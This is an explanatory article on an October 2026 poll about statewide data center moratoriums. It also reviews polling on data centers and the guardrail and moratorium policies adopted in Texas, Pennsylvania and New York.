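# The October 2026 Semafor poll on data centers: whether guardrails reduce support for statewide moratoriums

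## What the October 2026 poll found and the background to it

On 15 October 2026, the news outlet Semafor published the results of a poll about statewide moratoriums on data centers, the buildings full of computers that store and process data and that AI companies use to train and run their models. A moratorium legally stops new data centers from being approved or built in a state, usually for a fixed time or until the state has written rules for them. Morgan Chalfant (2026) reported in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that AI companies can weaken support for a moratorium if they commit to paying their data centers' electricity costs and reducing local environmental effects.

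The pollster, the sponsor, the dates, the sample, the wording of the questions and the percentages before and after the commitments could not be found. The reported result is that support for a moratorium softened with the commitments, but it is unclear by how much. A governor or a company would draw very different lessons from a drop of three points than from a drop of thirty. It also matters whether support started above or below half.

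Small changes in the wording of a poll question about data centers can change the results considerably. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a split-sample experiment by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, in a national survey of 1,952 registered voters that OpenAI paid for. TrueDot randomly divided the sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked the follow-up question only if they said yes. Of the whole second half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. Because the split was random, the 24-point gap comes almost entirely from how TrueDot asked.

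### Three attitudes that are easy to confuse

Semafor's headline, that Americans are open to data centers with guardrails, is broader than the poll's finding. Someone who stops supporting a statewide moratorium does not necessarily want more data centers. They may prefer strict limits or think that towns should decide. Someone who moves from "strongly support" to "somewhat support" has also softened but still backs the moratorium.

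In other polls, the share of people who oppose data centers differs widely from the share who want to ban their construction. In early September 2026, The New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters whether they supported building data centers for AI in the United States. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* reports that 61% opposed it and 34% supported it, but only 38% wanted a total ban on further construction, while 56% favored limits. A good part of the opponents therefore did not want a total ban. Support for a ban can also exceed opposition to a local data center. In a survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, nearly half backed a temporary construction ban, although slightly more people would support a data center near their home (38%) than oppose one (34%), according to Axios'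 *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026).

Opposition also rises as data centers get closer to home. Lundry recounts a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town. A moratorium is a statewide question, so a company that persuaded a state's voters to reject one could still face majority opposition in every town where it wanted to build.

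Earlier in the year, Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* reported Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers where they live. This does not contradict the October article, because Gallup asked about construction nearby, while the October poll asked about a statewide halt and what companies could offer to avoid it.

In this debate, "guardrails" mostly means conditions under which a data center may go ahead, such as paying its own grid costs or limiting its water use. Semafor used the word that way in August when it described Republican candidates who called for guardrails instead of a moratorium, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Republicans scramble to remake stance on data centers* (2026). But a Quinnipiac University poll from around the start of October asked about guardrails for AI development, and nearly three-quarters of voters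 said they would be more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter ones. According to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), the choice was between safety and slowing down on one side and fast innovation on the other. That result doesn't show whether voters would accept a data center that pays its electricity bill. In the same poll, nearly three-quarters opposed AI data centers in their communities.

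### What data centers are and how much power they draw

Data centers hold servers, storage systems and networking equipment, and most of what people do online passes through them. They predate the AI boom. Tangle's *Data center pushback grows* traces them to the mid-20th century and identifies a 2006 Google facility as the first "hyperscale" data center, the industry's term for the largest type.

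AI has led to many more data centers because training a model and answering its users' requests both take large amounts of computing. Demand rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026. These companies need very large tracts of land, so they have moved into farming and ranching areas.

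Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) counted more than 3,000 data centers in operation in February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development. Of the existing ones, 87% are in urban areas and 89% are within five miles of another. But two-thirds of the planned ones are in rural areas, and 39% are in counties that have none today. Virginia has the most of both, with 398 operating and 287 planned, and many of its existing ones are in Loudoun County, outside Washington. Georgia and Indiana each have more planned than operating (141 planned and 94 operating in Georgia, 54 and 38 in Indiana). About 42% of American adults live within five miles of an existing or planned data center, so when pollsters ask about one "near your home", the question describes a realistic situation for many respondents.

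A count of facilities doesn't show their size, which the industry measures by electrical draw in megawatts (a million watts) or gigawatts (a thousand megawatts). Many of the local restrictions on American ballots in 2026 applied only to data centers above 25 megawatts. The average American household draws a little over one kilowatt around the clock, so 25 megawatts is roughly the steady demand of 20,000 homes.

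The biggest proposals are far larger than the 25-megawatt threshold. Stratos, an AI campus that developers want to build north of the Great Salt Lake in Utah, would draw up to 9 gigawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). That is 360 times the threshold and more than a tenth of the Texas grid's record peak demand of about 85.5 gigawatts. In Texas, large customers have asked to connect roughly 200 gigawatts of new load, according to Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, who said there was "literally no way" to meet it. That total is uncertain. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), published three weeks earlier, put the requests at more than five times the record peak, which would be over 400 gigawatts. Even the lower figure is more than twice the record peak, and demand on this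 scale raises the question of who pays for new power plants and lines.

### Who decides whether one goes up

No single authority approves a data center in the United States. A developer usually needs local approval first, because towns and counties control land use through zoning. They can refuse to rezone farmland for industry or forbid data centers in their codes. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, defended that power in remarks that WSHU reported, saying towns have a right to decide a project is not appropriate for them.

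States can overrule their towns, though. In Utah a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority approved early plans for Stratos, and it has the power to override county zoning. State governments also hold several levers of their own:

- A legislature can pass a moratorium or write rules on water and energy use.
- A governor can act on the subsidies. J.B. Pritzker of Illinois announced a pause in the state's tax breaks for data centers and asked lawmakers for a new statute on their water use, energy use and non-disclosure agreements, as Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, reported.
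- A state can close the door to the grid. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, froze new grid connections for data centers in August 2026.

State utility commissions set electricity rates, and so decide how much of the cost of serving a data center falls on other utility customers, mostly households. Congress has little direct say in this. Under a 1978 federal law, it can tell the commissions to consider a new standard but cannot make them adopt it, according to The New Republic's *What Is This Bipartisan Data Center Bill Really About?* The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would require states to consider a standard under which data centers cover the cost of the grid upgrades they need. Congress does have the power to tax, and Grayson Flood of Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, told the magazine that he would like it to tax data center tenants on the electricity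 they use, which would set a minimum payment in every state.

AI companies had already made a promise much like the first one in Semafor's poll. According to the White House, nearly 200 utilities and AI companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, committing to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills. The pledge is voluntary and has no means of enforcement. So when a pollster asks people to imagine that companies commit to paying, some may think of a binding condition from a state commission and others of a voluntary pledge, and the two groups may react differently.

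### Local bans, state moratoriums and a national one

By August 2026 more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). These measures vary widely. Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* lists those that went before voters that autumn. In Ohio, Hubbard proposed to ban data centers of any size, while Urbana proposed a ban that exempted certain facilities below 7.5 megawatts. North Berwick, Maine, proposed a permanent ban on buildings of 25,000 square feet or more. Four other Maine towns, Eliot, Freedom, Peru and Wiscasset, considered only moratoriums in the strict sense, which are temporary pauses rather than bans with no end date.

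A statewide moratorium replaces this patchwork with one rule. For example, the bill that Maine's legislature passed in April 2026 would have stopped permits for data centers with a load of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. By June, lawmakers in about a dozen states had introduced moratorium bills, as Fortune (2026) reported, and New York's lawmakers had passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers.

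The effect of a statewide moratorium depends on what companies had planned to build in that state. Pew Research Center counted six planned data centers in New York in February, against 287 in Virginia. People in the two states who tell a pollster that they favor a statewide moratorium are therefore endorsing policies with very different effects.

The national version is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 to halt data center construction across the country. A developer turned away by one town can try the next, and one turned away by a state can take the jobs and tax revenue to another state, but under a national halt the only alternative is to build abroad. Semafor's finding covers only statewide moratoriums. Someone could consistently support a ban in their own town but oppose a moratorium for their state, or want a national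 halt because a statewide one would just send the construction to another state.

### Whom pollsters ask, and how precise the answers are

Polls on data centers survey different groups. Some, including Pew's and Gallup's, cover all adults. Others cover registered voters, whether or not they turn out, or the smaller group of likely voters, whom the pollster expects to vote, usually based on their stated plans and whether they have voted before. Likely voters are the natural group to survey when predicting an election, but a poll of all adults better describes what the country thinks. "Americans" in Semafor's headline could mean any of these three groups.

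The margin of error is the range within which a poll's figure would usually fall through chance in sampling alone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, and at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is at most

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*).

A CNBC poll taken from 14 to 18 October 2026, the same week as Semafor's report, shows how sample size affects the margin of error. Hart Research Associates and Public Opinion Strategies interviewed 1,000 registered voters, for which the formula gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points. They asked only about half of those voters about a data center near home, and for 500 people the formula gives 4.38 points. Both figures match the margins CNBC published. Halving the sample widens the margin by about 40% because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

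On that question, 63% opposed an AI data center within ten miles of their home and 13% supported one, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. Sampling error could put the true share of opponents anywhere from about 59% to 67%, a clear majority at either end. That margin covers only sampling error, not the effects of a leading question, people who never answer pollsters, or respondents who would behave differently if a project came to their town. When a poll compares two randomly chosen groups, such as one that heard about the companies' commitments and one that did not, the margin on the difference between them is larger than the margin on either group's figure, by about 40% if the groups are equal in size.

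### A year of rising opposition

The trend is best measured by asking the same question repeatedly, because changes in the answers then cannot come from changes in wording. Since 2025, Embold Research has asked Americans on behalf of Heatmap Pro, Heatmap's research arm, whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live.

In September 2025 the country was evenly divided on data centers, with 43% in support, 42% opposed and 15% unsure, according to Townhall's *Is America Getting Over Its Data Center Panic?* (2026). By May 2026, when Embold surveyed 4,118 registered voters, opposition had reached 71%. Of all respondents, 55% said they would "strongly" oppose such a project, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. In August, a survey of 2,045 registered voters found 75% opposed and more than six in ten strongly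 opposed.

Opposition then fell four points from August, to 71% in October. Townhall, a conservative outlet that favors construction, took this as a sign that the backlash was losing momentum. Heatmap's Robinson Meyer wrote more cautiously that it may be peaking, "or at least plateauing at a high level". Meyer's reading fits the numbers better, because the fall only returned opposition to its May level, 29 points above the first round. If the October sample was about as large as August's, the fall is probably more than chance, since the margin of error on the change would be a little under three points, though weighting the samples widens the true margin somewhat.

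Nearly all of the change came from Republicans and independents. Republican support for a nearby data center rose from 23% in August to 34% in October, and opposition fell from 66% to 58%. Independents' views improved by nine points, while Democrats' views barely changed. In October, opponents still outnumbered supporters in every partisan, age, racial and gender group.

Other pollsters found similar results, and differences in wording largely explain the variation. Gallup found 71% of adults opposed to new AI data centers in their area in March 2026. When Pew Research Center asked in the summer how comfortable people would be with a new data center operating in their area, 60% said not too or not at all comfortable, 19% said somewhat comfortable, and only 7% said extremely or very comfortable. Another 12% had not heard of data centers. People with mild doubts could choose Pew's middle answer,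 and the same group may be among the roughly one quarter of voters in CNBC's poll who neither supported nor opposed a data center within ten miles. A promise about bills or water seems most likely to win over these people, but they are considerably fewer than those already opposed.

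## The case for letting construction continue

People who want data center construction to continue disagree about what developers should have to do in return. Some would allow a project only under conditions that a state can enforce. Others expect new rules mainly to slow construction, and would rather have faster permits, more power plants and voluntary commitments from the companies. Both groups oppose a long moratorium, but their plans would protect households very differently if a company broke its commitments.

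### Building under binding conditions

The most general plan is a Data Center Bill of Rights, which Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, described to registered voters in July 2026. Its *Data Center National Polling* (2026) lists five rights the plan would give voters in a community where a company is building a data center: a say in the process, transparent agreements, affordable electricity, disclosure of the costs to the public, and disclosure of the data center's electricity use. The description includes no enforcing agency or penalty. A developer would clearly have to publish its agreements and power use, but it could not guarantee affordable electricity by itself because state utility commissions set the rates.

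Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), thinks people's biggest complaint is that developers and officials shut them out of decisions about their own communities. Justice's *On Data Centers, Voters Prefer Guardrails and Transparency Over Moratoriums* quotes his examples, which are non-disclosure agreements, tax subsidies negotiated in private and energy costs passed on to other people. If that is the main grievance, residents need information and bargaining power more than a halt. ARI also publishes a guide for residents and local officials. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Data Center Playbook for Local Advocates and Lawmakers* reports the guide's conclusion that data centers can bring substantial tax revenue and jobs, but only when governments require transparency, make developers pay for infrastructure and secure enforceable community benefits.

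Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, used the same name for a different proposal in August. MeriTalk's *Rep. Ro Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* reports that his House resolution calls for keeping data centers at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and hospitals, and for an independent impact report before any approval. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and has no legal force. Khanna also wants states to be able to pause construction until protections are in place, whereas ARI offers its rules as an alternative to a moratorium.

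In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott's plan came with specific duties and agencies to enforce them. Abbott, a Republican, had been one of the industry's keenest supporters. In November 2025 he joined Google's chief executive to announce a $40 billion investment and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott, Google Announce $40 Billion Investment In Texas* (2025). On 10 June 2026 he told the state's Public Utility Commission (PUC) to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure that serves them, as the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026) announced. Most of his other conditions needed new laws, and the legislature's next regular session was not until January 2027. The law firm Gray Reed lists what Abbott asked lawmakers to require of data centers:

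- add to the state's generating capacity as well as its demand
- use water-efficient technology such as closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water
- report electricity and water use to the PUC every year, if they are large
- reduce the effect on neighbors, for example with setbacks and quieter equipment.

He also wanted to repeal the industry's sales tax exemptions.

Abbott toughened the plan twice before the November election. On 3 August he ordered the PUC and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data center project waiting to connect. The audit covered tax incentives, power demand, water sources, cooling, ownership and effects on the community, and Abbott wanted projects that failed to comply kept off the grid, according to Holland & Knight's *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT stopped approving data centers of 75 megawatts or more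 to start drawing power. The pause may not have covered smaller projects or those with no grid connection, according to Mondaq's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks For Data Center Developers* (2026).

Then on 21 September Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air pollution and stormwater permits, to stop approving data centers until ERCOT finished its review. ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed* reports that Abbott's letter also added a new condition that data centers lower residential electricity bills. This goes further than requiring data centers to cover their own costs, which could leave everyone else's bills unchanged.

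Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, went further than Abbott in turning conditions into documents that developers sign. Shapiro had also welcomed the industry, including a $20 billion investment by Amazon in 2025. In February 2026 he announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Requirements, at first as voluntary standards. An executive order of 18 August then tied them to state environmental permits for data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. A developer can now sign a "consent order and agreement" with the state's Department of Environmental Protection, a binding contract with penalties for breaking it. National Law Review's *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers* (2026) sets out what a developer who signs must do:

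- secure enough energy to cover the facility's full peak demand
- pay all the grid costs that the project causes
- buy a growing share of its energy from clean sources in Pennsylvania, from 10% at the start to 32% by 2035
- recycle water and use closed-loop cooling where feasible
- keep to strict limits on backup generators
- publish its energy and water use every year.

The department can audit the developer. Violations bring automatic fines, and the department can revoke the permits.

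Signing is optional, however. Shapiro's press office announced that the department would review applications "only if" developers had made a legally binding commitment, but the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) includes a slower route for developers who refuse. The department will not begin reviewing their applications until they have every local approval and any water authorization they need, and will not issue any permit until it has reviewed all of the applications. Developers who refuse also lose a sales tax exemption on equipment. Shapiro is "betting they won't" take this route, according to the headline of Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026). That may be a reasonable bet if a company is in a hurry to open, but less so if a developer already has local approval and can wait.

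The towns have more certain protection than the electricity customers. On either route, the department will not issue a permit until the project has local zoning approvals. But Shapiro cannot set electricity rates, so his order directs his energy counsel to argue before the utility commission for rules that make data centers pay. Until the commission adopts them, the promise to cover all grid costs binds only the developers who sign.

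Shapiro's order has won support from people who usually want different things. Rob Bair, president of the state's building trades council, said Pennsylvania did not have to choose between construction jobs and protecting consumers, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the order a strong start. But the Better Path Coalition, which wants a three-year moratorium, said anything less would be inadequate, according to PhillyVoice's *Gov. Shapiro imposes restrictions on 'speculative' data centers* (2026).

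Other governors took similar steps. In September, Maryland's Wes Moore, a Democrat, tied state incentives for large projects to a new review and promised not to "go around a local community's 'no'", according to Heatmap's *Should You Trust a Politician's Pivot on Data Centers?* (2026). Utah's Spencer Cox, a Republican who had defended a 40,000-acre project, signed an order meant to calm fears about bills and the Great Salt Lake, as E&E News' *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown* reports.

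By August many Republican candidates were also calling for guardrails. Semafor, quoted by Political Wire, reported that they wanted to protect skeptical communities and end the industry's tax breaks, and that they presented themselves as more nuanced than their Democratic opponents. These were campaign positions, and the winners would still have to write the laws that set out what developers must do and which agency would check that they did it.

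In *Texas Statewide Data Centers Polling Memo* (2026), Mitchell Brown, a partner at the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found Abbott's plan very popular and advised politicians to offer jobs, school revenue and lower bills alongside the guardrails. "Whoever owns enforceable protections owns this issue," he concluded. Cygnal finished its interviews on 31 July, three days before Abbott froze grid connections, so the results cannot be read as approval of the freeze.

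### Building faster with few new limits

President Donald Trump has made data centers a national priority. In January 2025 he hosted the announcement of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that aimed to "immediately" spend $100 billion on them. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to speed up data center permits. The order directed the Environmental Protection Agency to change regulations under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws where they held up qualifying projects, and to find polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse, according to Mondaq's *Data Center Permitting On The Fast Track In PA*. When Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze grid connections a year later, Trump told Punchbowl News, "I think that's a mistake," according to KERA News' *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation* (2026).

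Trump accepts that data centers should pay for their electricity, but has relied on the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge to make them do it. Business groups like this arrangement. The pledge is not binding, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business group, says in *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* (2026) that it "would require" operators to cover their costs.

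One argument for building quickly is foreign competition, above all from China. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model policies for conservative state lawmakers, makes a general version of this argument in its *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord*. Developing and running AI takes more and more data centers, and other countries are competing to host them. ALEC argues that if American states add cost, delay or uncertainty, the investment will go abroad, and Americans will get AI tools later and pay more for them.

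This argument is weaker against a statewide moratorium, since a company can still build in another state. It gets stronger as more states adopt moratoriums at the same time, particularly states with cheap power and land, because a project that moves also has to apply again for permits and grid connections. How much time the country would lose depends on how many other states have power to spare.

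Jobs and tax revenue are easier to promise to a particular town. *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that data centers can bring thousands of jobs and millions of dollars in revenue to nearby communities, and that moratoriums would deprive them of both. It does not separate temporary construction jobs from permanent ones, a distinction that matters a great deal to a town that will have the building for decades. The revenue also depends on the state's tax rules, because a state that exempts a data center's equipment from sales tax gives up part of that money. Abbott, Moore and many Republican candidates wanted to end data center tax breaks, and ARI warns that generous exemptions can keep the promised benefits from reaching residents.

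Reason mainly proposes producing more power. The article treats fear of higher bills as the main cause of the backlash and concedes that the fear is sometimes justified, citing price rises on PJM, the country's largest grid. But if the problem is that demand has outrun supply, adding supply makes more sense than blocking customers. Reason would make it easier for power companies to meet the demand, and praises laws in Ohio and New Hampshire that let large users buy electricity from private suppliers outside the central grid. Data centers supplied this way can also open sooner, because they avoid much of the wait for a grid connection. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has proposed exempting off-grid data centers from federal regulations.

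Some in the industry go further and say data centers are good for everyone's electricity bills. According to E&E News' *Texas saddles up for data center clash*, technology and power companies meeting in Houston praised the construction boom as a cure for problems from high power prices to slow growth. Townhall argues that most broad claims against data centers are false or exaggerated. It would leave the remaining local concerns to residents, local politicians and the companies, and it regards sweeping restrictions as economic self-harm.

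Supporters of fewer limits and supporters of binding conditions disagree most directly about who should have the final say over a project. ALEC's principles include "ministerial approval", under which officials must approve any application that meets the written rules. Shapiro's order makes every large project depend on local approval. Under the Pennsylvania system, a town could still reject a data center for reasons no rule covers, such as the loss of farmland, if its zoning gave it that discretion, but it would have little room to do so under ALEC's.

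### Whether a company's own commitment is enough

A week after Abbott froze grid connections, the companies had begun offering their own commitments, which KERA News lists. Meta said it already pays for the infrastructure that connects its data centers to the grid, and announced a fund for water and energy projects, teachers and first responders. Google endorsed high standards, including paying for the energy and infrastructure its growth requires. OpenAI promised to pay for its own infrastructure, support new sources of power and minimize its water use. Amazon promised to comply with Abbott's standards.

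Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that these came quickly, while a statute might have taken until 2027. But the same letters weaken the warning that conditions will drive investment abroad, at least for these four companies. They told Abbott they would meet his standards, and if they can afford to, a law with the same standards should not make them leave. The burden would fall mainly on developers who had not planned to comply or could not afford to. Shapiro wants to keep some of those developers out, because he considers most of the more than 100 data centers proposed in Pennsylvania speculative and expects them never to be built.

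Gina Hinojosa, a state representative who was then Abbott's Democratic opponent, drew the opposite lesson from the companies' enthusiasm. "Guidelines from the governor aren't laws," she said in her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott's Data Center Plan* (2026), and asked what would happen if the companies did not comply, or on the day after the election. She called for a moratorium until the legislature could write real protections. Her point about laws does not require a moratorium, because a legislature can also write rules while construction continues.

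Texas had already done some of this. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, required regulators to write new disclosure rules for very large electricity users and decide how to divide the costs of serving them. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* reports that the law also gave the grid operator a way to cut power to data centers in an emergency. Its Republican supporters were thinking of the 2021 winter storm, when more than 200 people died and millions lost power while industrial plants kept running.

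A law on costs also has broad support in Congress. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, though the bill would only make states consider a rule that data centers pay for grid upgrades. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors technology companies, backed the principle but objected to singling out one industry. Its *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) argues that every large user should pay for the upgrades it needs. This seems right as a matter of cost, since a new power line is just as expensive when a steel mill needs it.

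Passing a law does not guarantee that companies will follow it. Texas already required data centers to answer a survey about their water use, and failing to answer can be a misdemeanor. E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* reports that only 17% answered, according to what state officials told lawmakers in June. A separate, voluntary survey also got a response rate below 30%. Any conditions on data centers need an agency with the staff and the will to check that companies meet them.

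### Whether officials weaken conditions later

Many opponents suspect that conditions mainly serve to get projects approved, and that officials will relax them once the public stops paying attention. On 27 October 2026 Politico published a report that seemed to confirm this suspicion. Raw Story's *MAGA governor's closed-door Big Tech meeting comes back to haunt him* (2026) recounts that Abbott's senior staff held a private "transmission roundtable" on 16 December 2025. The list of confirmed attendees included Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the state's top electricity regulator, the head of ERCOT and the four largest transmission companies, but no one from the state agency that represents residential ratepayers. One attendee told Politico that Abbott's staff made clear that data centers were welcome and that the state would help clear obstacles.

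Two days later, ERCOT's head presented a faster process for connecting data centers, similar in several ways to a proposal that Google and another developer filed the same day. Within a quarter, large users' requests for power rose from 48 to 198 gigawatts, and they later passed 470. This growth may explain why published totals for the Texas queue differ so much. The records do not show whether Abbott attended the meeting, and his office did not tell Politico whether he knew of it. According to the office, Abbott's staff used the meeting to demand that the industry change its ways at once for the good of Texans, which is hard to reconcile with the attendee's account or with the faster process that followed.

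The meeting took place almost six months before Abbott announced his first conditions, so Townhall was wrong to treat the report as news that he was now easing them. The report does give reason to doubt how firmly the same officials would enforce conditions against companies they had recently helped. State Representative Wes Virdell, a Republican, said Abbott changed his position only after seeing polls.

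Campaign donations add to the doubt but don't settle it. Abbott raised about $9 million from donors with data center ties between July 2025 and October 2026, or 13% of his total, according to The Texas Tribune's *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center-related donors* (2026). His largest monthly sum from them, $2.8 million, came after he froze grid connections. The donors may have hoped to soften the rules, or they may just have wanted a Republican governor. Only $4.9 million came from people and companies that develop, own or operate data centers, and some of the remaining donors have many other business and political interests.

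Events after the election are stronger evidence. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that TCEQ resumed its normal review of data center permits in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost. Abbott had told the agency to wait until ERCOT completed its audit. TCEQ justified resuming by saying that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, but ERCOT told ABC13 that the audit would not be complete until 10 December. TCEQ soon issued an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

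Even the information was incomplete. In ERCOT's preliminary findings, questions about effects on the community could not be answered for 70% of the medium-sized projects. ABC13 asked whether the new permits met the conditions in Abbott's September letter and had received no reply by publication.

Supporters of binding conditions can fairly reply that Texas never made most of its conditions binding. Abbott acted through letters to agencies, and his office could end a pause as easily as he had begun it. The pause was also the first thing to lapse in November, so the episode is as much a warning about moratoriums that depend on one official as about guardrails. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen, a consumer group that criticized the resumed permits, told ABC13 that a governor who was serious would have called a special session of the legislature and paused construction "in a more formal and legal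 way". The same reasoning applies to rules on costs and water.

Pennsylvania's contracts should hold up better, because a developer who has signed one has accepted fines and possible loss of its permits. But the order behind them lasts only until a governor amends or rescinds it, and residents cannot sue to make the state apply it. Shapiro asked for a statute, which would be harder to undo. The state House passed one with votes from both parties, but the Republican leaders of the state Senate refused to bring it to a vote, according to FOX 29's *Gov. Shapiro signs executive order putting guardrails on Pennsylvania data centers* (2026).

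## The case for a moratorium first

In Pennsylvania, developers can keep applying for permits while Shapiro's proposed statute is pending in the state Senate. Supporters of a moratorium instead want a state to write its rules before approving large data centers. Many of the rules they want resemble the ones that Abbott and Shapiro announced.

### Why the halt should come before the rules

A data center that gets its permits today may run for decades, and rules that a legislature passes next year may not apply to it. Liz Moran of the environmental law group Earthjustice made this case when New York's legislature voted for a pause in June 2026. In Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*, she welcomed the chance to review the industry before New Yorkers felt the "buyers' remorse" of other states. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*,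 an essay published shortly before the November election, gives the example of California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed rules that let the industry keep building, most of which will not take effect until 2028.

This argument is stronger for some harms than for others. A state cannot easily remove a new gas pipeline or restore paved farmland, and a town that has signed a long tax exemption may have to honor it. Electricity rates are easier to correct because a utility commission can change what an existing data center pays, although households may have paid too much in the meantime.

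Supporters also think a pause would give the public more bargaining power. On 13 July 2026 a coalition of environmental, religious and community groups told New York's governor that towns could not be left alone to face "one of the world's wealthiest, most powerful, and most complex industries", in a letter published by Food & Water Watch (2026), an environmental group that campaigns for moratoriums nationwide. A town has limited leverage when a developer can go to the next one, but the developer has to deal with the state if the whole state stops issuing permits. Secrecy weakens towns further. Pat Garofalo complains in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Applauds New York State Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that for years companies have negotiated large public benefits behind closed doors and left residents with the costs.

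Supporters' third complaint is that nobody can enforce a voluntary promise. The Common Dreams essay dismisses the technology companies' pledges at the White House as self-regulation and attacks the Ratepayer Protection Act for not binding the states. According to the essay, Senator Chuck Schumer of New York called the bill a "fraud" and rallied Democrats to defeat it. A moratorium gives companies a reason to want binding rules quickly, since they cannot build until the rules exist. A state would still need inspectors and penalties to enforce those rules once construction resumes.

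Food & Water Watch was the first national group to call for a full national moratorium. Its first letter to Congress, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (December 2025), cites pollution, water, electricity prices and the effects of AI on jobs. More than 520 organizations had signed a second letter by June 2026, according to the group's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends a time-limited moratorium to give states, local governments and utility commissions time to write regulations.

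### What New York's legislature passed

On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 102 votes to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). For one year, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation could not issue a permit to any new data center with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Projects already under construction could continue, and existing data centers could renew their permits.

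Most provisions of the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would stay in effect after the moratorium ends. The act would require utilities to put large data centers in a separate class of electricity and water customers and charge that class the full cost of serving it. Developers would have to hold a public hearing at least three months before getting a permit, and to fund improvements in the host community, such as heat pumps, broadband or drinking water systems. Data centers of 5 megawatts or more would have to pay construction workers the prevailing wage, the standard local rate on public projects. Renewable sources would have to supply a third of these data centers' electricity from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040.

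The timetable would allow a data center to get its permit before the state had finished its environmental report, and perhaps before the special rates applied. The department would have 18 months to finish the report, which would recommend further laws and regulations, but it could issue permits again after 12. Utilities would have until June 2030 to put the special rates fully into effect, although any utility that asked for a rate change before then would have to include them.

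### Hochul's change of mind and her order

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat who was running for re-election, at first resisted a statewide moratorium. On 28 May she told reporters that siting a data center was "a local decision for municipalities" (French, 2026, *New York's governor doesn't support statewide data center moratorium*). On 14 July she signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide halt in the country. She said the scale of the 30 pending applications had helped convince her (WXXI News, *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*), and she made the pause a centerpiece of her campaign.

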